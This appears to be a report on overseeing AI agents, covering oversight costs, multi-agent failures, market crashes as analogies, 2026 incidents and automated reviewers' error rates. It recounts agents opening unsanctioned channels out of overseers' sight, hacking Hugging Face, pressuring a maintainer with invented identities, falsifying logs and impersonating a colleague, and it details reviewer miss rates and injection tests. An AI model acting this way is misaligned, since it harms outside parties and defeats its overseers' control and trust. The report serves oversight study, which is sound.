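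In science, a correct-looking result may come from a bad method, as with the single fruit fly used to represent the whole group. Passi and Singh describe a quick check from the same laboratory. The agent had to label when a fly's leg was on the ground and when it was swinging forward. The lead researcher, whom they call Ryo, plotted the positions of the left and right front legs as two lines. A walking fly moves these legs alternately, so the lines should rise and fall in turn. If they don't, something has gone wrong before the labelling starts. The check takes seconds and doesn't require reading logs, but only someone who knows how flies walk would think of it.

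It can also miss mistakes that let the program run without errors and leave the graph looking plausible. Python counts from zero and MATLAB, another programming language, counts from one, so an agent that moves data between them without adjusting for this can shift every label by one video frame. Ryo knew about this problem, but a reviewer who didn't would need some other check, such as comparing a few labels with the video.

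The team also debated how much of the method to put in the prompt. In one small experiment, the agent did slightly worse with a sparse prompt, but a detailed one cost more to run. The supervisor worried that a detailed prompt could "smuggle a solution" into the task. She was concerned with testing agents fairly, but her point also applies to ordinary delegation, because a scientist who has to spell out every step has already done much of the work.

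### What close oversight costs

One version of the argument that oversight doesn't scale is that supervising agents closely removes some of their value. Passi and Singh make this argument, as do Gardhouse and colleagues, who see the ability to work autonomously as the main attraction of agents. Neither work measures how much value close oversight removes.

It is easy to overstate how much approval requests reduce an agent's usefulness. Most people who use an agent want finished work and value autonomy as a way to get it. Suppose an agent does a job that would take a person two hours and asks for permission 40 times. Yan's participants took about eight seconds an action, and at that pace the approvals would take a little over five minutes. Even at a minute each, the person would still save 80 minutes.

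The larger drawback of requiring approval is that someone has to be available to give it. The company Nuro runs research agents overnight, and its engineers find finished code to review in the morning. An agent that needed approval at midnight would sit idle until someone came to work.

Anthropic reports that users at business customers that adopted auto mode, which removes the prompts, submitted about 25% more pull requests (proposed sets of code changes). This is weak evidence that auto mode caused the difference, because people who adopt it may already have been more productive or had more suitable work. The figure also doesn't measure the size or quality of the submissions.

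The extra code still needs review. If reviewers are busy 75% of the time, 25% more submissions would keep them busy 94% of the time, and in the simple queue model the average time to a decision would quadruple. Auto mode therefore shifts some of the human work from approving single actions to reviewing finished changes. That may well be an improvement, since reviewers can schedule finished changes and take the riskiest first, but the saving is smaller than the 25% suggests.

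Anthropic's staff have delegated more of their work than most. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August, the agents that employees ran interactively were working six hours for every hour the employees worked. Reading everything their agents wrote would take even non-technical employees half their working week. Instead, employees have taken up what the report calls meta-work, such as monitoring the agents and building tools that show what the agents are doing. The share of meta-work rose from 10% to 22%, according to *Anthropic 사내 고용 변화* (2026), a Korean summary of the report.

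The Korean summary also says that about 80% of the time in interactive sessions was spent waiting for human input. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’*, reports that this waiting made up 80% of session delays, a much weaker claim. If delays took up only a tenth of each session, waiting for people would account for 8% of the time. Hochstein (2026), in *Anthropic and the changing nature of work*, takes the report to mean that agents spend more time waiting than working, which fits the Korean version.

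Even on that reading, the waiting may matter little. Hochstein notes that the report never discusses whether keeping agents busy matters to the business. An idle agent costs far less than an idle employee, and a draft that waits until after lunch may cost the company nothing. The rise in meta-work is also ambiguous. Companies staffed by people spend a good deal on managers too, and 22% could be worth spending if the agents' output is valuable enough. The report found that output rose as employees adopted agents, but its authors acknowledge that the timing of adoption was not random.

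### Errors that nobody catches

The harm from too little oversight is harder to measure, because nobody records an error they haven't noticed. *Anthropic 사내 고용 변화* reports that Anthropic's staff deleted or reversed code written by agents no more often than code written by people. This is reassuring about obvious faults, but staff would have no reason to remove code because of faults they hadn't noticed.

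Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, looked for the origins of such errors in 95 failed runs of six multi-agent systems. They had a language model read each run in full and find the earliest error that led to the failure. Half of these errors occurred in roughly the first fifth of the run, and the visible symptom typically appeared after another two-thirds of the run. A person who checks only at the end therefore lets the agents build a great deal of work on a mistake.

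In one documented run, an agent in a simulated software company had to ask a colleague called Alex Turner where to find some code. Instead of looking Turner up in the directory, it renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to a different colleague, and spent the remaining 81 turns reporting that it was waiting for a reply. Someone who checked the chat in the first few minutes could have stopped the run.

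In 72% of the failed runs, evidence contradicting the error appeared in the record before the failure, and in 88% of those runs no agent acted on it. Approving a plan at the start would have missed many of the errors, because 34 of the 95 arose while the system was carrying out a step. Restoring the agent's own state to just before the error would have been enough in only 35 runs, since in most of the others the fault lay in a plan or policy that the agent would have followed again. Gardhouse and colleagues also doubt rollbacks because some actions leave no safe state to return to.

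Because Wang and colleagues examined only failures, mostly on test questions, they can't say how often agents fail in ordinary work or how much damage the failures do. The damage can vary widely. Gardhouse and colleagues describe an agent that lost more than $1,000 and gave away a PlayStation while running a vending machine at the *Wall Street Journal*. Hiring someone to check every sale would have cost more than that. At Anthropic, by contrast, auto mode blocked an agent that tried to stop processes across about 2,000 computing units and had queued deletions that would have ended training jobs on hundreds of processors.

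Whether close review is worth its cost also depends on how well people do it. Suppose one action in 10,000 causes a loss of $50,000, an average of $5 per action, and a one-minute review costs $1. A reviewer who stops 13.6% of the harmful actions, like Anthropic's testers, saves 68 cents per review, which is less than the review costs. One who stops 59.6%, like Yan's participants, saves almost $3. Better reviewing can therefore make oversight affordable without making it faster. The loss and wage figures are invented, but this conclusion doesn't depend much on them.

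### One researcher and dozens of agents

One person can supervise far more work when software can check the result. In August 2026, dozens of Claude agents wrote the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles published a proof in 1995, after a reviewer's question two months into checking it exposed a gap that took over a year to close. The agents rewrote a simplified version of that proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step.

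According to Anthropic, the agents worked for 11 days, and human input on the mathematics consisted of occasional instructions from one researcher, Tianyi Peng, such as to get a particular theorem "done soon". The agents proved 30,300 intermediate theorems, or about 115 an hour, day and night. That is almost twice as many as the reviewer in the queue model could approve at a minute each. The finished proof has 13 million lines, which would take a person 150 days to read at one line a second without sleeping.

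Peng didn't have to read the proof because Lean checked it, and a separate program confirmed that the theorem matched the version in Mathlib, the main public library of mathematics in Lean. That version relies only on definitions the agents hadn't written, so a bad definition of theirs could waste their time but couldn't make the conclusion false. A person had to trust the checker and the statement of the theorem, but not the agents.

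The checker did not keep the work organised. In the early attempts, the agents lost track of where the project stood and stopped working together effectively. The project succeeded after Peng's team moved it to Prove2Me. DAPLab (2026), the Columbia University laboratory that helped build the platform, explains that it links mathematical statements in a single tree and tracks which depend on which. The agents used this tree to decide what to prove next. Much of the human supervision therefore went into designing the conditions for the agents' work, and a count of Peng's instructions leaves out that design effort.

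The goal was also unusually clear. The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it* reports that a mathematician with a five-year grant for the same task thinks we can learn nothing about mathematics from the result, but a great deal about what formalisation can now do. Everyone already knew what the agents had to prove and that a proof existed. Few companies can state what they want from an agent so exactly, and developers' tests cover only the cases that somebody thought of.

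Even here, Lean checked only the proof, not the agents' conduct. If an agent had deleted another project's files, the proof would still have passed. Someone had to limit what the agents could access on the computers they used, just as a person running an agent on their own laptop does.

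## Incidents in systems of many interacting machines

Supervising each agent in a system separately can miss failures that arise from how the agents interact. Reid and colleagues give the example of a contractor who asks an employer's chatbot to arrange a flight to Sydney for a conference. The chatbot passes the request on accurately to a booking agent, but the contractor hasn't mentioned a departure airport or a class of travel. The booking agent assumes that the traveller is an executive leaving from head office, and buys a business-class ticket from the wrong airport. Someone who checked each agent separately would find an accurate message from the chatbot and a valid booking based on assumptions that are usually right.

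That mistake costs the price of a ticket, but failures between machines have cost far more in financial markets, where automated programs traded with one another long before AI agents existed. In July 2026, two incidents with AI agents tested whether people could notice and stop this kind of failure.

### How faults arise between agents

The booking agent went wrong because it filled a gap in a message without asking. Such failures seem to be common. Reid and colleagues cite a study by Cemri and colleagues in which roughly a third of the failures in multi-agent systems came from poor coordination between agents, such as withholding information or not asking for clarification.

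Errors also pass from one agent to the next, because agents tend to accept the work they receive. In a study by Barrak, one agent made a plan, a second carried it out and a third criticised the result. A flawed plan was the strongest predictor of failure, and the later agents corrected only a small fraction of earlier errors.

Adding more agents as checkers may help less than it appears to. Suppose three agents check invoices in turn, and each misses one error in ten. If their mistakes are unrelated, only one error in 1,000 gets past all three. But if all three run on the same model and miss the same errors, one in ten gets through, and the person who signs off the invoice sees three approvals.

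When agents respond to one another over many rounds, the group may do something nobody intended even if each agent follows its instructions. Testing the agents separately can't reveal this, and neither can assigning a supervisor to each.

A larger system also makes oversight saturation more likely, because reviewers must check interactions as well as agents, and the number of possible interactions grows faster than the number of agents. If every agent can contact every other, n agents form n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so four agents form six pairs and 20 agents form 190.

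Hiring more reviewers relieves saturation, but if each reads only one agent's record, they may still miss this kind of fault, which may be apparent only to someone who reads several records together.

Better design can prevent some of these failures without extra supervisors. If the chatbot had to submit a form with a field for the departure airport, the booking agent would find the field empty and could send the question back to the contractor. Someone could also compare the finished booking with the original request. This would check the whole system at once, but it helps only if the company can still cancel the ticket.

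### Who can intervene

Who can intervene depends on who governs the agents. Reid and colleagues distinguish three levels, based on the least governance that any two interacting agents share.

| Level | What the agents have in common | Who can intervene |
|---|---|---|
| One organisation | The same organisation governs all of them | The organisation, over every agent |
| Shared rules | Their owners have agreed to the same rules | Each owner over its own agents, and the operator of the shared environment over what happens there |
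| Open environment | Voluntary standards at most | Each owner over its own agents, and everyone else over their own systems |

At the first level, the organisation can stop anything if it notices the problem and knows what to stop. At the second, an online marketplace might suspend a seller's agent for breaking its rules, but a buyer whose agent is dealing with that seller can only withdraw. At the third, a website owner can block a stranger's agent but cannot stop it from trying elsewhere.

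A company can move to a different level without noticing. Reid and colleagues warn that a customer-service agent designed to talk to people may end up talking to a customer's agent. The company then controls only its half of the conversation and no longer the whole system.

Automated markets offer a test of the first two levels. A trading firm governs all of its own programs, while an exchange sets rules for many firms and can halt trading on its own venue. These markets are useful evidence about what people can do when machines interact faster than anyone can follow, although trading programs follow much narrower instructions than AI agents and don't make up plans as they go.

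### The crash of 6 May 2010

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, US share prices collapsed and recovered within minutes. The two main market regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), published joint findings that September. The CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events* lists these findings alongside the regulators' earlier and later reports. Berman (2010) explained how SEC staff reconstructed the event in *Market Participants and the May 6 Flash Crash*.

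At 2:32 pm, a large investor began using a program to sell 75,000 E-Mini contracts, whose value follows the S&P 500 index of large American companies. The contracts were worth over $4 billion, according to *Crash Cart*, a statement by CFTC commissioner Chilton (2010). Buyers were already becoming scarce. Standing offers to buy had covered about 100,000 contracts that morning, but only 15,000 by 2:40 and about 1,000 some four minutes later. The price fell 5% in five minutes.

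At 2:45:28, an automatic safeguard at the exchange, CME, paused trading in the contract for five seconds. FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* reports that selling pressure then eased, buyers returned and the price began to recover. No person had to notice the fall or approve the pause, and five seconds was too short for anyone to investigate. The timing suggests that the pause helped the recovery, but no one can be certain what would have happened without it.

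The investor's program kept selling. It had sold about 35,000 contracts by 2:45, or some 2,700 a minute. It sold the remaining 40,000 by 2:51, at more than twice that pace, while the price was rising. A supervisor who watched only this program would have seen its fastest selling during the recovery. The danger depended on how few buyers were left and how other firms' programs reacted.

Traders couldn't see this clearly either. The number of offers close to the current price held steady for most of the day, and the gap between the best buying and selling prices stayed small even as prices fell. Both are usually signs of a healthy market. Only the full list of offers, which the CFTC analysed afterwards, showed how many buyers had gone.

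CME's pause covered only its own contract. Shares trade on many venues, where the crisis came after 2:45. Hundreds of stocks and exchange-traded funds fell to absurdly low prices, some to a penny or less. Procter & Gamble's share price was down 23% one minute and 36% the next, then rose more than 25% in five minutes.

Machines and people both contributed to buyers withdrawing. Many firms had their own automatic pauses and limits on how much they could hold or lose. Once these took effect, people had to decide whether to continue. They told SEC interviewers they didn't know whether prices were really moving that fast or their data were wrong. They couldn't trade on wrong data, and many didn't want to trade if the prices were real, so they traded less or stopped.

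Each firm acted reasonably in stopping machines whose behavior its people didn't understand, and by the usual standards this was good oversight. But so many firms withdrew that too few buyers remained to hold prices up. Berman attributes part of the damage to firms pausing at different times and in different ways. When an exchange pauses trading for everyone, no one is left trading in a market that has lost half its buyers.

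Regulators responded with a shared rule that exchanges would pause trading in a share if its price moved by 10% or more within five minutes. People chose the threshold in advance, and software applied it. In the first few months, the rule paused trading in about a dozen shares, which gave regulators some evidence of how it worked outside a crisis. Berman still thought it treated only the symptom, because it did not address the orders and withdrawals that cause prices to lurch. The investor could have dealt with one cause before 2:32 by giving its selling program a price or time limit.

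Circuit breakers may be harder to design for AI agents than for markets. A sudden fall in price is an obvious reason to pause trading, but few other systems have a single number that everyone watches. A brief market pause also works because it gives other traders time to send new orders. A five-second pause before an agent deletes a folder helps only if a person or another program uses it to check the command.

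How quickly investigators could find out what had happened also depended on whether a single exchange ran the market. The CFTC needed a few weeks to assemble the data on the E-Mini, which traded on one exchange. The SEC needed a dedicated team and three months to combine the records for shares, because every exchange kept them differently. When agents from many companies interact, investigators will probably also have to combine records kept in different ways.

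### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Two years later, Knight Capital, a broker that accounted for about a tenth of trading in US-listed shares, took about 45 minutes to stop its own system, even though it controlled every part of it. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes what happened and was part of a settlement in which Knight neither admitted nor denied the findings.

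In late July 2012, Knight installed new software on the servers that split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. A technician missed one of the eight servers. When the market opened on 1 August, seven servers worked correctly, but the eighth ran an old program that no longer counted the shares it had traded, so it could not detect when an order was complete. Another part of Knight's system detected this but didn't pass the information on. Knight made over 4 million trades from 212 customer orders, at about 1,500 trades a second, and lost more than $460 million.

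People had several opportunities to intervene. From about 8:01 that morning, an internal system sent staff 97 emails that named the fault, but Knight hadn't designed them as alerts and staff didn't generally read them. After the market opened at 9:30, senior staff saw a very large position building up in one of the firm's accounts. Their monitoring screen had no alarm, did not display the account's limit, and lagged when trading was heavy.

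The account had a limit of $2 million, but no software enforced it. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion in shares it hadn't meant to buy, and it had sold another $3.15 billion it hadn't meant to sell. If those positions had built up at an even pace, they would have passed $2 million within the first second. A person watching a screen couldn't have acted fast enough to enforce the limit, but a simple program could have.

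Knight lost an average of about $10 million a minute because its system traded so quickly, and the trading went on for 45 minutes while its technology staff looked for the fault with the system still connected to the market. In one attempted repair, they removed the new software from the seven servers that had it, which made those servers malfunction like the eighth. The SEC concluded that the staff had needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system.

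The staff didn't know what was wrong, and cutting off a large broker in the middle of the morning would have caused problems of its own, so disconnecting was a harder choice than it looks in hindsight. That is a good reason to decide beforehand when to disconnect, for example by telling staff to do so whenever a position passes its limit and nobody can explain why within a minute. They would sometimes disconnect a healthy system, but a few needless interruptions would have cost far less than $460 million.

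Knight already used automatic shutdowns for some strategies in one of its trading groups. Ten months earlier, it had lost nearly $7.5 million by generating live price quotes from test data. It fixed the system involved but did not ask whether its other systems could make erroneous trades. The SEC criticised this habit of changing only what would stop the same problem from recurring.

### 1,200 agents and a message board

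In July 2026, agents that OpenAI meant to keep apart began exchanging messages, and hundreds of them attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI was testing the agents' hacking skills with fewer safeguards than it applies to its products. It invited METR, an independent evaluator, to study their behaviour. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents used an improvised message board to send over 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July. About 700 of them took part in the attack.

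People could have read the messages, although the numbers suggest a case of oversight saturation. At 30 seconds each, 70,000 messages take about 580 hours to read. Doing that over five days would take roughly five people reading around the clock, or 15 people working eight-hour shifts. The load was lighter in the first three hours, when 53 agents posted 1,188 messages, which three or four readers could have kept up with.

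Thirty seconds an item is optimistic, since METR found many messages hard to interpret without knowing what the agents were working on. About 6,000 of the items were files that agents had broken into hundreds or thousands of pieces, which software would have had to put back together. At two minutes an item, the review would have needed about 20 people working at once. But a handful of messages would have been enough to show that something was wrong, because OpenAI hadn't permitted these agents to communicate with one another.

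The more important failure was that knowledge of the channel didn't reach the people who could have acted on it. Some OpenAI staff had seen an earlier version of the board weeks before the attack. The dates come from METR, OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
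| 12 May | An agent leaves the first known message for other agents |
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees an agent using the message board |
| 27 June | On-call staff trace a security alert to the board and let the evaluation continue |
| 4–5 July | The agents' activity causes an outage, and OpenAI opens a security investigation |
| 6–8 July | OpenAI rebuilds the affected service, which erases the board, and restarts the evaluations |
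| 8 July | Agents set up a new board |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face's systems |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces a security incident |
| 19 July | A new alert leads OpenAI to start stopping the evaluations |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects the alert with the breach at Hugging Face |

According to OpenAI, the leaders of the July investigation didn't know about the message board or understand what it meant that agents were communicating. They treated the outage as a security fault, repaired it and let the evaluations resume. The agents had a new board within about a day and used it for 11 days before the 19 July alert.

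Poor visibility therefore caused problems before volume did, but it doesn't fully explain the failure. On 27 June, the on-call staff had the relevant fact and judged that the evaluation could continue. More readers wouldn't have corrected that judgement. A rule that any unauthorised contact between agents stops the evaluation might have, much as a rule on disconnecting might have helped at Knight.

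OpenAI has since adopted something similar. After the most severe alerts, staff must pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert was false. This default matters more than the exact time limit, because staff who are unsure must now pause the activity, whereas uncertainty at Knight led to more trading. Thirty minutes would have been fast enough for an attack that took days to develop, but at Knight two-thirds of the 45 minutes would have passed.

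OpenAI also has software that reads its models' written reasoning, but it did not run it on these evaluations. The company says the current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach at Hugging Face. That is plausible, but the company judged this after the event, when it knew what to look for, and it had been improving its monitoring in the meantime.

When the investigators turned from the messages to the agents' own records, there was too much to read. METR's team of three had six days on site and about 1,300 transcripts, each covering one agent's reasoning and actions. Many ran to several million tokens, the fragments of words that a language model processes. Even if the average were only a million tokens, or about 750,000 words, a person reading 250 words a minute would need 50 hours for each transcript and 65,000 hours for all 1,300, which is more than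 30 years of full-time work.

The team had to delegate most of this reading to AI agents, which it described as often unreliable. One agent left a large amount of data out of a draft figure, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The agents also tended to adopt the viewpoint of whichever agent they were reading about. They produced over a thousand pages of analysis, which the investigators couldn't fully check either. The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the incident, and METR couldn't rule out that it had misled the investigators. The records were also flawed, because agents had falsified entries in about 7% of the transcripts, though METR found only small-scale attempts.

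On these estimates, the transcripts would take about a hundred times as long to read as the messages. Monitoring the messages between agents may therefore take much less work than monitoring each agent, and it is also more likely to reveal what they are doing together. In METR's random sample of 30 agents, nine had received assignments that led back to a single coordinating agent, a pattern that is hard to see in any one transcript. This approach saves work only if people know which channel to watch, and these agents also used a few others.

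Neither company could see the whole incident. Hugging Face cut off the agents' access to its systems on 13 July but had no way of stopping the agents themselves, while OpenAI could stop them but didn't know they were responsible. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* says that OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, the day after the public announcement, as a customer asking whether the breach had affected its own data. Three days later, the two companies compared stolen credentials and realised they were probably investigating the same incident.

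Reid and colleagues write that an organisation enters an open environment by choosing to operate there. OpenAI set up a system under its own control, but its agents crossed into other companies' systems without OpenAI having chosen to operate there. A company therefore can't rely on its intentions to determine which level applies, or who will need to intervene when something goes wrong.

Even OpenAI, which owned the agents, also could not stop them immediately. It began to shut down the evaluations on 19 July. By 23 July, it believed it had stopped everything using the family of models involved, but six days later it found another version still running.

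### The maintainer who refused

Later the same month, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had its own incident during a hacking exercise that it ran 122 times with seven models. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 19 unsanctioned actions directed at real people and organisations on the internet, in 10 of the runs. In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project and used invented identities to press one of the project's maintainers to accept it, but the maintainer refused.

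AISI took up to three days to notice the agent's actions, which took place between 25 and 28 July. The institute had no monitoring designed to follow the exercise as it ran. On the morning of 28 July, its general security monitoring flagged unusual data leaving one of the test systems. Staff began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes, and within an hour they had ended every run and isolated the machines.

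AISI was therefore slow to detect the problem but quick to respond. A faster response would have saved minutes at most, while live monitoring might have saved days. AISI probably responded quickly partly because it controlled all the runs and could end them without asking anyone. But it could not recall messages that its agents had already sent to strangers, and it needed help from GitHub, the site that hosted the project, to remove what the agents had left there.

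The attempt on the software project failed because of a maintainer who had no authority over the agent and no connection with AISI, but did have control over the project. A proposed change has no effect until a maintainer accepts it, so doing nothing was safe, and the maintainer had time to be suspicious. This is a human in the loop in the strict sense, and the circumstances were favourable. The maintainer knew the project, whereas Anthropic's paid testers, who approved most of the dangerous commands they saw, were working in somebody else's test environment.

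AISI cautions that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on human vigilance, with no technical barrier that would reliably stop a more capable agent. An agent can also approach many maintainers, and it needs only one to be tired or trusting. If 20 maintainers each had a 95% chance of refusing a harmful change and decided independently, the chance that all 20 would refuse would be only 36%.

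This was also partly an incident between agents. AISI ran the exercise as separate attempts, but one agent left public messages offering to cooperate with others on the same challenge, along with instructions for using accounts it had set up. Later agents found and used these. A reviewer who examined each run separately could have missed where that help came from.

The interaction also makes the figure of 10 runs in 122 harder to interpret. Nine of the ten involved Anthropic's Mythos 5, which AISI used in 43 runs, and one involved GPT-5.6 Sol, which it used in 35. These counts are weaker evidence of a difference between the models if some agents built on what others had left behind, because the runs were then not independent. The rate is also a poor guide to how often agents behave this way in ordinary use, because AISI had allowed internet access, switched off some of the developers' safety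 filters, and in some runs mistakenly led the agent to believe that it could not solve the task within the rules.

### Failures and successes that go unreported

Nobody would have known how significant the maintainer's refusal was if AISI hadn't examined the incident from the agent's side. It would have looked like one of the many routine rejections in open-source projects. Oversight often succeeds without the person involved learning what would have happened otherwise.

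Case reports can't establish how often human reviewers miss harmful changes. Suppose the public learns of ten harmful changes that got past a reviewer. Reviewers might have stopped 99% of 1,000 attempts or half of 20, and the ten reports would look the same in either case.

Failures can also go unnoticed. AISI is auditing its past evaluations for similar behaviour it may have missed. Axios notes that in the weeks after the attack on Hugging Face, Anthropic and Meta both disclosed that their models had also broken into real systems during testing. These disclosures may mean that such incidents are becoming more common, or only that companies have started looking for them.

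The sources also had reasons to present events in a certain way. OpenAI could remove confidential information from METR's report, although METR says this took out nothing important to its conclusions except where the report notes otherwise. METR also acknowledges considering whether its report might discourage other companies from inviting investigators, and says this affected some drafting decisions. Investigators who know how a case ended can also overstate how clear the early signs were. The 97 emails at Knight stand out now, but the order doesn't record how many other automated messages the staff received that morning.

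Companies could collect better evidence by recording when nothing went wrong. OpenAI's new rule should produce such a record, because each severe alert will lead either to a pause or to a finding that the alert was false. If the company published how many alerts staff received, how many led to a pause and how many of those pauses proved necessary, outsiders could begin to estimate how often people intervene correctly. They would still need planted tests, or audits of activity that raised no alert, to learn what the alerts missed.

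## Tests of software that reviews agents in place of people

Emre Kazim, a co-founder of the AI governance company Holistic AI, argues in SiliconANGLE's *Human-in-the-loop has hit the wall* (2026) that if people can't check everything agents do, software can check most of it and call a person for the rest. People would write the rules and set the thresholds, and one AI system would apply them to another. Kazim has a commercial interest in this approach, but developers of coding agents have reached much the same view. According to the unofficial *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), by November 2026 an automated reviewer was on by default in interactive Claude Code sessions under every subscription plan.

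### How an automated reviewer works

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, published in March 2026, describes the design. Fixed rules allow most actions immediately. The agent may read and search files, and it may edit files inside the project folder, where the user can restore earlier versions. Every other action, including shell commands and web requests, needs a language model's approval before it runs. The model first gives a one-word verdict and is instructed to stop the action if in doubt. If the verdict is to stop, the model reviews the same material again, this time with reasoning, and may allow the action after all.

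Suppose a user asks the agent to clean up old branches, which are parallel versions of a project's code. The agent lists the branches on the shared server and prepares a command to delete those that match a pattern. The reviewer should block the command, because the user may have meant only the copies on their own machine and the deletion can't be undone. The agent then receives the reason for the refusal and looks for a safer way to do the job. After three refusals in a row, or 20 in one session, Claude Code stops and asks the user. If the agent is running in the background with nobody to ask, Claude Code ends the run.

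The agent may also hand part of the job to a second agent. The reviewer checks this handover because, in the second agent's session, the first agent's instructions look like they came from the user. When the second agent finishes, the reviewer reads everything that agent did and attaches a warning if something looks wrong.

*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar reviewer for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The agent works freely inside a sandbox and needs approval only to act outside it. In an illustrative sample of 10,000 actions at OpenAI, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox. The reviewer approved 713 of the other 720. After the seven refusals, the agent found another way forward in four cases and asked the user in three. With manual approval, the user would have faced 720 prompts.

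### Published error rates

In March, Anthropic reported that its reviewer stopped 0.4% of the harmless actions in a sample of 10,000 real actions from its staff's sessions. It also tested the reviewer on 52 real cases in which an agent had tried something dangerous that went beyond its instructions. The reviewer let through 17% of them, or about nine.

With only 52 cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%, even if the sample were random. Narrowing that to three percentage points either way would take roughly 600 cases. The sample isn't random, because Anthropic collected the cases from sessions in which an employee refused the action or it was flagged later, which leaves out any harm that went unnoticed. Anthropic also used these cases to tune the first check, which may make the results look better than they would on new cases.

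The second check accounts for most of the misses. The first check alone missed 6.6% of the dangerous actions and stopped 8.5% of the harmless ones. The second check clears about 95% of those false alarms, but it also lets through roughly ten more of every 100 dangerous actions. If a miss is 50 times worse than a false alarm, as Turan assumed, the second check is worth having as long as fewer than about one action in 65 is dangerous.

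In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer detected the danger but was wrong about what the user had agreed to. For example, a user who asks an agent to "clean up the PR" (pull request) hasn't necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the project's shared history. Anthropic tried rewording the reviewer's instructions, but the drawbacks of every fix it tried outweighed the benefits.

Anthropic reported in August 2026 that Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, had spent two weeks inserting synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions to test the reviewer. Apollo shared a set of successful attacks, and Anthropic responded mainly by giving the reviewer more information, such as whether a code repository was public. Apollo then tested the reviewer again, using attacks Anthropic had never seen. Across the shared and unseen attacks, the share of attacks the reviewer missed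 fell from 12% to 7%.

On the unseen attacks, the reviewer caught about half of those it had previously missed but missed about 2% of those it had previously caught. If its miss rate on the unseen attacks had also started at 12%, it would have ended at about 8%, so the improvement doesn't seem to come only from patching the attacks that Apollo had shared. But Apollo designed these attacks to find weaknesses, so 7% is not an estimate of the miss rate in ordinary work. Anthropic published no new false-alarm rate with this result.

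| Reviewer | Test cases | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, March 2026 | 52 real cases of agents exceeding their instructions | 17% |
| Anthropic, March 2026 | 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data outside | 5.7% |
| Anthropic, August 2026 | Apollo's synthetic attacks, after the changes | 7% |
| OpenAI, April 2026 | Synthetic cases of agents exceeding their instructions | 9.7% |
| OpenAI, April 2026 | Synthetic cases of agents following hidden instructions | 0.7% |

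The worst figure is the only one from real cases. OpenAI's 0.7% miss rate, the best figure, depends partly on what the company counted. Trębacz and colleagues note that it covers three kinds of attack, and that including others, such as destructive deletions, raises it to 9.8%. They add that most of the extra misses were not serious enough to need stopping, and that researchers often agreed with the reviewer. OpenAI also estimated how often its reviewer raised false alarms by comparing its decisions with users' approvals. If some users approved carelessly, a few of the apparent false alarms may have been correct.

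In a separate test commissioned by Anthropic, Trajectory Labs measured how much a reviewer adds to an agent's own defenses. It hid instructions in material that agents had to read. The attacks succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol 19% of the time without the reviewer and about 6% with it. None of 720 attempts succeeded against Anthropic's models with auto mode on, but only 0.09% succeeded with it off, so the test shows very little about what Anthropic's reviewer contributes. Both companies' products have changed since the test in July.

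### Why most alerts are false

If agents take 100,000 actions, 100 of them dangerous, a reviewer with the error rates that Anthropic reported in March would catch about 83 of the dangerous actions and miss about 17. It would also stop 0.4% of the 99,900 harmless actions, or about 400. That makes about 483 alerts, of which about one in six would be for a dangerous action.

In general, if a share d of all actions is dangerous, the miss rate is m and the false-alarm rate is f, the share of alerts that are real is

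d(1 − m) / (d(1 − m) + (1 − d)f).

When d is small, the second term in the denominator dominates, because there are so many harmless actions to stop by mistake.

| Dangerous actions per 100,000 | Caught | Missed | Harmless actions stopped | Alerts that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 830 | 170 | 396 | 2 in 3 |
| 100 | 83 | 17 | 400 | 1 in 6 |
| 10 | 8 | 2 | 400 | 1 in 49 |
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 400 | 1 in 480 |

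Even a person who checked all 483 alerts would need only about eight hours at a minute each, compared with more than 40 working weeks for 100,000 actions. Fewer than 483 cases would reach a person, because the agent usually tries another route after a refusal.

Refusals are also weak evidence that a reviewer is useful. Anthropic takes the fact that about 10% of sessions at the company Gusto include a refusal as a sign that the reviewer is useful. That may be right, but false alarms alone could produce the same rate. If each session had about 26 actions to judge, a reviewer that wrongly refused 0.4% of safe actions would refuse at least one in about 10% of sessions.

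A person who handles the alerts can undo the software's work by approving dangerous actions it flagged. If people stopped only 13.6% of the real dangers among these alerts, the same share as Anthropic's paid testers, they would approve 72 of the 83, and the software and people together would stop 11 dangerous actions out of 100. People would probably take more care over an action that software had already flagged. But someone who finds that five alerts in six are false may start to approve them out of habit, and if only one in 49 is real, it is hard to imagine anyone staying alert for long.

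One solution is to make some actions harder for people to approve. In auto mode, the reviewer is designed never to approve certain actions, such as sending company secrets to an outside service, even at the user's request. To go ahead, the user has to switch auto mode off or run the command personally. This extra step should stop people from approving by reflex, but it also makes each false alarm about these actions more of a nuisance.

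### When the agent and its reviewer make the same mistake

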